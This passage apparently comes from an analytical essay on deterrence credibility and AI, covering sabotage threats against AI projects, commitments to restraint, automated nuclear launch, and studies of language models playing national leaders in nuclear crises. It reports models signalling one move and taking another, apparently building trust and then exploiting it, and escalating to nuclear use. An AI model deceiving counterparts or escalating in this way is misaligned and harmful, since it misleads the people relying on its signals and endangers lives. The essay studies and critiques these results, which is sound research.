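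On the past-actions view, Americans would judge Chinese threats by China's record, most of which comes from disputes unlike this one. Delaney mentions China's many "final warnings" that came to little, and thinks the United States might mistake a serious threat for another empty one. Press would expect this history to matter little, as Khrushchev's abandoned deadlines did. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results support an intermediate view, since yielding over one kind of issue had a much weaker effect on challenges over another. A closer precedent may be American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to MAIM.

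A state cannot gain a reputation for resolve from sabotage that nobody knows it carried out. Even so, Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters whether or not the victim can identify the culprit.

Unclear red lines also make it unclear when a reputation is at stake. As with the Senkaku islands, inaction hurts a state's reputation only if others thought it had committed itself to act. If nobody knows where China's line is, Beijing can let an American advance in AI pass without seeming to retreat. This gives it less reason to fight for its reputation, but it also makes its threat less believable than if inaction would damage that reputation.

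### Threats over AI in 2026

Iran has explicitly threatened AI facilities, though for a different purpose from MAIM. In October 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, threatened cables, data centres and AI facilities in the region if the war escalated sharply again (Fortune, *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities*, 2026). At the end of November he threatened US-linked data centres in the Middle East if the White House ordered new strikes on Iran (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026). Iran was threatening something valuable to the United States to deter an attack on itself, and had not demanded that Americans stop developing AI. Both threats were conditional, so Iran would not be backing down if it did nothing while the United States held off.

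The United Arab Emirates had already taken the danger seriously. In September, after Iranian attacks, it was revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI data centre, one of the largest outside the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that Iran had named the site as a target and that a network of smaller, hardened sites would replace the single campus.

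An expensive redesign is better evidence of what a government believes than its statements are. But the redesign does not help decide between Press and his critics, because Iran's attacks had shown that it was both willing and able to strike. The redesign also suggests a problem for MAIM, since a state may respond to a credible threat by dispersing and hardening its data centres instead of giving in, and Hendrycks and colleagues regard hardening as destabilising.

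In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) describes a former American official's proposal to consider striking Chinese data centres. The proposal did not commit the US government to anything, so the government would lose little by ignoring it.

Some specialists want the United States to declare a policy for protecting American AI from theft and sabotage. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts for their research agenda, *AI Security Priorities*, and the experts ranked a national AI deterrence strategy as the most important of the priorities they considered. A detailed and largely classified policy would guide officials' responses to attacks, and a deliberately vaguer public statement would warn adversaries. Gekker and colleagues argue that other states may now consider such attacks an acceptable risk, because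 the United States has not said how it would respond and private companies own most of the assets. The strategy would work against MAIM. If the United States convinced China that it would punish sabotage, China would have less reason to expect the United States to back down when threatened with sabotage.

### Promises to show restraint

If threats cannot reliably stop the leading state, its rivals must consider what it would do with its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is more likely if that state cannot commit in advance not to dominate them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States might make such a commitment. It defines restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy. The purpose is to protect the United States from a war that its rivals might start out of fear.

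Two problems make such a promise unusually hard to believe. The power-shift problem is that a state's conduct today may be a poor guide to its conduct once AI has made it far stronger. A penalty that seems large now may also seem trivial then. The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change, either because new officials take over or because current ones become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

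Patell and Guest examine four kinds of costly signal, using a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Signal | When the state pays | What changes if it keeps its promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It avoids the cost | A public pledge that would be damaging to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | Nothing | The immediate expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later | Nothing | The upkeep of a foreign base |
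| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers the cost | Assets held by a third party |

Sunk costs, such as mobilising troops, and installment costs, such as maintaining a base, can demonstrate resolve, but they are poor signals of restraint. Suppose the United States would lose 4 from a preventive war, and dominance would be worth 5 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would give up as much as 4 to avoid the war. The aggressive government would give up as much as 9, because it would avoid the war and also gain dominance. It can therefore match any sacrifice the restrained government is willing to make, so rivals cannot tell from the sacrifice which government they face.

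Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they penalise only a government that breaks its word. In Patell and Guest's model, a penalty at least as large as the gain from dominance deters an aggressive government. Citing the 2014 review by Dafoe and colleagues, they say a state can use its future benefits as collateral, but they doubt that reputation alone would be enough here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if their country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state might not need those dealings. Some penalty would remain, because the United States might do better as a prosperous leader than as a tyrant, but Patell and Guest think it is probably too small to deter a government from breaking its promise.

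The commitment formula, δb/(1 − δ), gives the same result. Suppose others' trust is worth b = 2 in each period and breaking a promise would gain the state 5. At δ = 0.8, future trust is worth 8, so the state keeps its promise, but at δ = 0.2 it is worth only 0.5, so the state breaks it. δ could fall this far even if leaders stayed just as patient, because it can also include the chance that trust will still be useful in the next period, and dominance could end the need for trust. A threat of sabotage avoids this problem because the state would carry it out while it still had rivals to impress.

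Patell and Guest therefore consider penalties that do not depend on reputation. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. But the chips would have to be worth a great deal to outweigh the gains from dominance, and an aggressive United States might take them back by force.

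Foreclosure guarantees would make domination impossible, or at least extremely difficult. The United States could build AI systems that lacked the most threatening capabilities, or that refused to use them against other countries no matter who gave the order. Rivals who were certain of such a guarantee would have no reason to fear domination. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and rivals could not easily rule out a secret system without these limits. Permitted research might still lead to new weapons. Each AI system would also have to pass the same limits on to any successor it helped to build.

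More ordinary measures include diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. None would be enough alone. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

### Why uncertainty helps

Delaney finds it hard to imagine the United States doing anything beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises. Patell and Guest largely agree about the hardest case, in which rivals are sure the United States will gain such an advantage and want to use it against them. But rivals are unlikely to be sure of either.

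In their model, a rival refrains from war if the chance that the United States will destroy its sovereignty is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from losing its sovereignty. If losing its sovereignty would be ten times as bad as war, the limit is 10%. A rival that is certain of American dominance will then go to war if it sees more than a 10% chance that the United States would abuse that dominance. But suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so. It can then accept a 40% chance of abuse, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. The American promise of restraint can therefore be much less credible and still prevent war, and it need only last until rivals expect to catch up.

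The same uncertainty makes threats of sabotage less credible, because a government that doubts the danger has less reason to risk a war over it.

### Resolve and restraint together

A state that wants others to believe its threats must also convince them that they will be safe if they comply. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI projects while racing ahead with its own. A reputation for resolve would not help China much in that case, because the United States would gain little by backing down.

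Whether showing resolve makes a state's promises of restraint less credible depends partly on how it shows that resolve. If the United States attacked a Chinese project over a minor advance, it would look resolute, but China might reasonably expect it to be even more aggressive once it was stronger. A signalling reputation is less likely to cause this problem, because it supports promises as well as threats, at least while the United States still needs others' trust.

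If adversaries are as biased as Mercer thinks, the prospects are worse. Chinese leaders would see American firmness as proof of an aggressive character, and American restraint as a sign that the United States was not yet strong enough to act aggressively. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's evidence against Mercer concerns judgements of resolve, not of good intentions. Even without bias, the power-shift problem gives Chinese leaders a good reason to discount American restraint, because a state that has never had a decisive advantage has had no chance to show that it would refrain from using one.

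## What happens to credibility when AI systems carry out threats or play the leaders?

A leader with a reputation worth protecting has a reason to carry out a threat when the time comes. If a machine could carry out the threat without further orders, the leader would not need that reason.

In the coercion game described earlier, a defender that had backed down in every previous dispute would still deter the challenger if it handed the decision to a machine set to fight.

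The Soviet Union built something close to this during the Cold War. Its Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter, used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it then found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a bunker, so a launch still required a human decision. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that a fully automated system would tie a leader's hands more tightly than a public threat or delegation to officers, because a computer would launch as programmed even if the launch were suicidal.

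But people would still have to build the system, switch it on and not override it, and a bluffer could claim to have done all this. Suppose a target thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader would personally order a strike and a 95% chance that the machine, if active, would launch one. If the target will back down only when the overall chance of a strike reaches 50%, it must be at least 40% sure that the machine is on. A reputation for honesty could supply that confidence, so automation partly replaces a reputation for resolve with one for honesty. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could also demonstrate the system or make public and private statements about it. Keeping the system secret would defeat its purpose, as Dr. Strangelove tells the Soviet ambassador in a film line quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019).

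### Does automation make a threat more believable?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested their theory on the British public and on Members of Parliament. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Putin kept control of the decision in one version, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detected the NATO attack. Participants then estimated the chance of a Russian nuclear strike if NATO attacked, and said how strongly they would support such an attack.

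| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a strike if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower (20% strongly opposed, against 10.9%) | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
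| Estimated chance of an accidental strike if NATO does not cross it | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

Participants in the first study were told outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second study omitted that statement because a real system might allow an override. The MPs read the second wording and saw both versions of the threat in random order.

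In theory, automation makes targets back down by making the threat more believable. The MPs' answers fit this theory badly, because automation made them less willing to cross the line without making them think a strike was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought it easier to justify a retreat to voters. Both explanations are possible, but they differ from the commitment mechanism that the experiments set out to test.

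The public's answers raise a different question about whether complying would make Britain safer. In the first study, automation raised participants' estimate of the chance of a strike by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, and their estimate of the chance of an accidental strike by slightly more if it did not. By these estimates, automation gave Britain no additional reason to comply. Participants may simply have become more cautious because the whole situation seemed more dangerous. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of accidents could help the coercer for this reason, but that fear also weakens the assurance that a state will be left alone if it gives in.

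*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the study, also included a vague warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Among the MPs, most of the gain in credibility came from making the threat explicit, which raised the estimated chance of a strike by about 4 points. Automating the threat added less than 1 point.

Both treatments stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated one added that the system was on. The experiments therefore left out the doubt that a real target would have. They also did not vary Russia's record of keeping its threats, so they cannot show whether automation helps a state with a poor reputation more than a state with a good one.

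In the 2025 version, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that leaders could weaken nuclear threats by declaring in advance that they will not back down. They did not test this, and the published article omits it. The idea relies on the same logic of tying hands, but it is risky when both sides do it. If Russia has automated its response and Britain has publicly ruled out retreat, neither can easily avoid a war, even if both want to.

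Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch systems. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it an error and did not pass it on. A fully automated system would have no officer to make that judgment. It might also act too fast for anyone to correct a mistake, and an enemy or a terrorist group might hack it. Developers have almost no real data on nuclear war to train such a system on.

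Governments have made promises that conflict with automated threats. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, as having said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons, but Schwartz and Horowitz say Russia has made no such pledge. A state that has made this pledge would have to break it openly to gain anything from an automated threat.

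Automation would probably do less for MAIM, where a machine would have no trigger as clear as a missile launch.

### AI models as national leaders

Unlike an automated launch system, which follows a rule that people chose in advance, a language model in a leader's place would have to judge for itself whether an opponent's threats were serious. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this in a simulated nuclear crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

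The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, declared what it intended to do (its signal) and chose what it would actually do. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and neither saw the other's signal until the following turn. A signal therefore could not deter the opponent's move on the same turn, but it became part of the record the opponent used to judge later signals.

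Signals matched actions about 70% of the time overall. The table gives each model's match rate and the share of ratings in which opponents called it "highly credible".

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals that matched actions | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Rated highly credible for recent signals | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Rated highly credible for resolve | 46% | 51% | 26% |
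| Games won against other models | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Opponents evidently noticed that Gemini was unreliable. But the match rates are cruder than they look. Payne gave every option a score, which the models could not see, and counted a match when signal and action were within 50 points. The scores of the milder options are close together, while those of most nuclear options are far apart. A model could therefore announce limited sanctions (20), carry out limited air strikes (60) and count as consistent, but it would count as inconsistent if it announced a nuclear test (250) and then threatened the opponent's forces with nuclear weapons (350).

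This may partly explain why Claude acted as it had signaled 84% of the time at low levels of escalation but much less often at higher ones, a pattern Payne interprets as building trust and then exploiting it. It doesn't explain why Claude nearly always went further than it had announced when its actions didn't match its signals at the higher levels.

Payne's rating for resolve is also closer to what this literature calls a signalling reputation, because it measures whether a player follows through on its stated aims and threats. GPT-5.2 scored highest on it but lost all four of its no-deadline games against other models. Payne attributes these losses to opponents who trusted it to show restraint and took advantage.

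A reputation for empty threats seems to have had little immediate effect. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats and often failed to back them up, while Claude made 34 and kept closer to its word. Opponents described the two models' credibility differently, but they de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest move the models made was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or 6.9% of the time.

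### The last turn of the Regime Survival game

One game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows how a player's past actions can mislead its opponent. Each side was told that defeat would destroy its government, and the game was limited to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it announced. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19 Gemini cited the gap between what GPT-5.2 said and what it did, and predicted an all-out conventional effort.

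GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as limited to military targets. An accident built into the simulation then escalated the campaign to full strategic nuclear war, and the game ended.

The record of the game gives little support for Payne's claim that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 signalled exactly the campaign it chose, but Gemini couldn't see the signal in time. GPT-5.2's stated reasons were that it was losing territory, had almost no time left and might face a coup. Press would have advised Gemini to pay attention to those stakes instead of the abandoned threats, and in this game that would have been good advice.

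*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on LessWrong, reasonably questions how Payne designed and interpreted the accidents. Once a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would escalate it by one to three steps, and accidents never de-escalated an action. Two of the three cases of full nuclear war happened when accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2, and in the third Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately.

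### How much of this did the design produce?

Press found that officials seldom mentioned an opponent's past bluffs, whereas Payne's models often did. However, each turn the simulation displayed the opponent's last five signals and actions, kept a longer record of major deceptions, and prompted the model to rate the opponent's credibility. The results show that models can reason from past actions when prompted, but not whether they would do so unprompted.

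The scenarios also assumed Schelling's view. In one, the models read that backing down would lead allies to reconsider their commitments, and in another that retreat would set off challenges around the world. Mercer and Press disputed these claims, but the models received them as facts. The rules also rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that chose the more forceful action. These conditions make it less surprising that no model made a concession.

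Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up escalation instead of restraining it. This conclusion relies on three games, one per model, in which each model played itself. Two copies of Claude, both highly credible, reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and finished on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2, also highly credible, played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, and two copies of Gemini, which had low credibility, reached the nuclear level first, on turn 1. These results do not fit Payne's conclusion, and three games would be too few to settle the question anyway.

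The most widely reported result, that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use, partly reflects the length of the games. If two players each had an independent 10% chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, about 96% of 15-turn games would include at least one use.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such games as evidence about human crises. Models learn from published writing on strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. They also learn from official statements, which exaggerate governments' willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on appearing willing. This account is plausible but untested. If it is right, models that reason like Schelling are not independent evidence for his theories, because they may be repeating what they have read.

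Other studies suggest that models also escalate outside Payne's simulation. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reports that all five models in an earlier wargame escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Newer models have since replaced the three that Payne tested. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and later versions of Claude and Gemini, to recommend a course of action in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers.

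Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. This inconsistency is a reason not to infer a stable strategic personality from a handful of games. However, the models in their study answered single questions and had no opponent whose record they could follow, so it is not a replication of Payne's.

Models' advice may reflect expectations about particular countries. Jensen and colleagues placed different nuclear-armed states in otherwise identical scenarios, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The scenarios gave no history of North Korean conduct, so the models must have drawn on associations from their training. But the result only covers advice to North Korea, and the models might assess its threats differently when advising its opponent.
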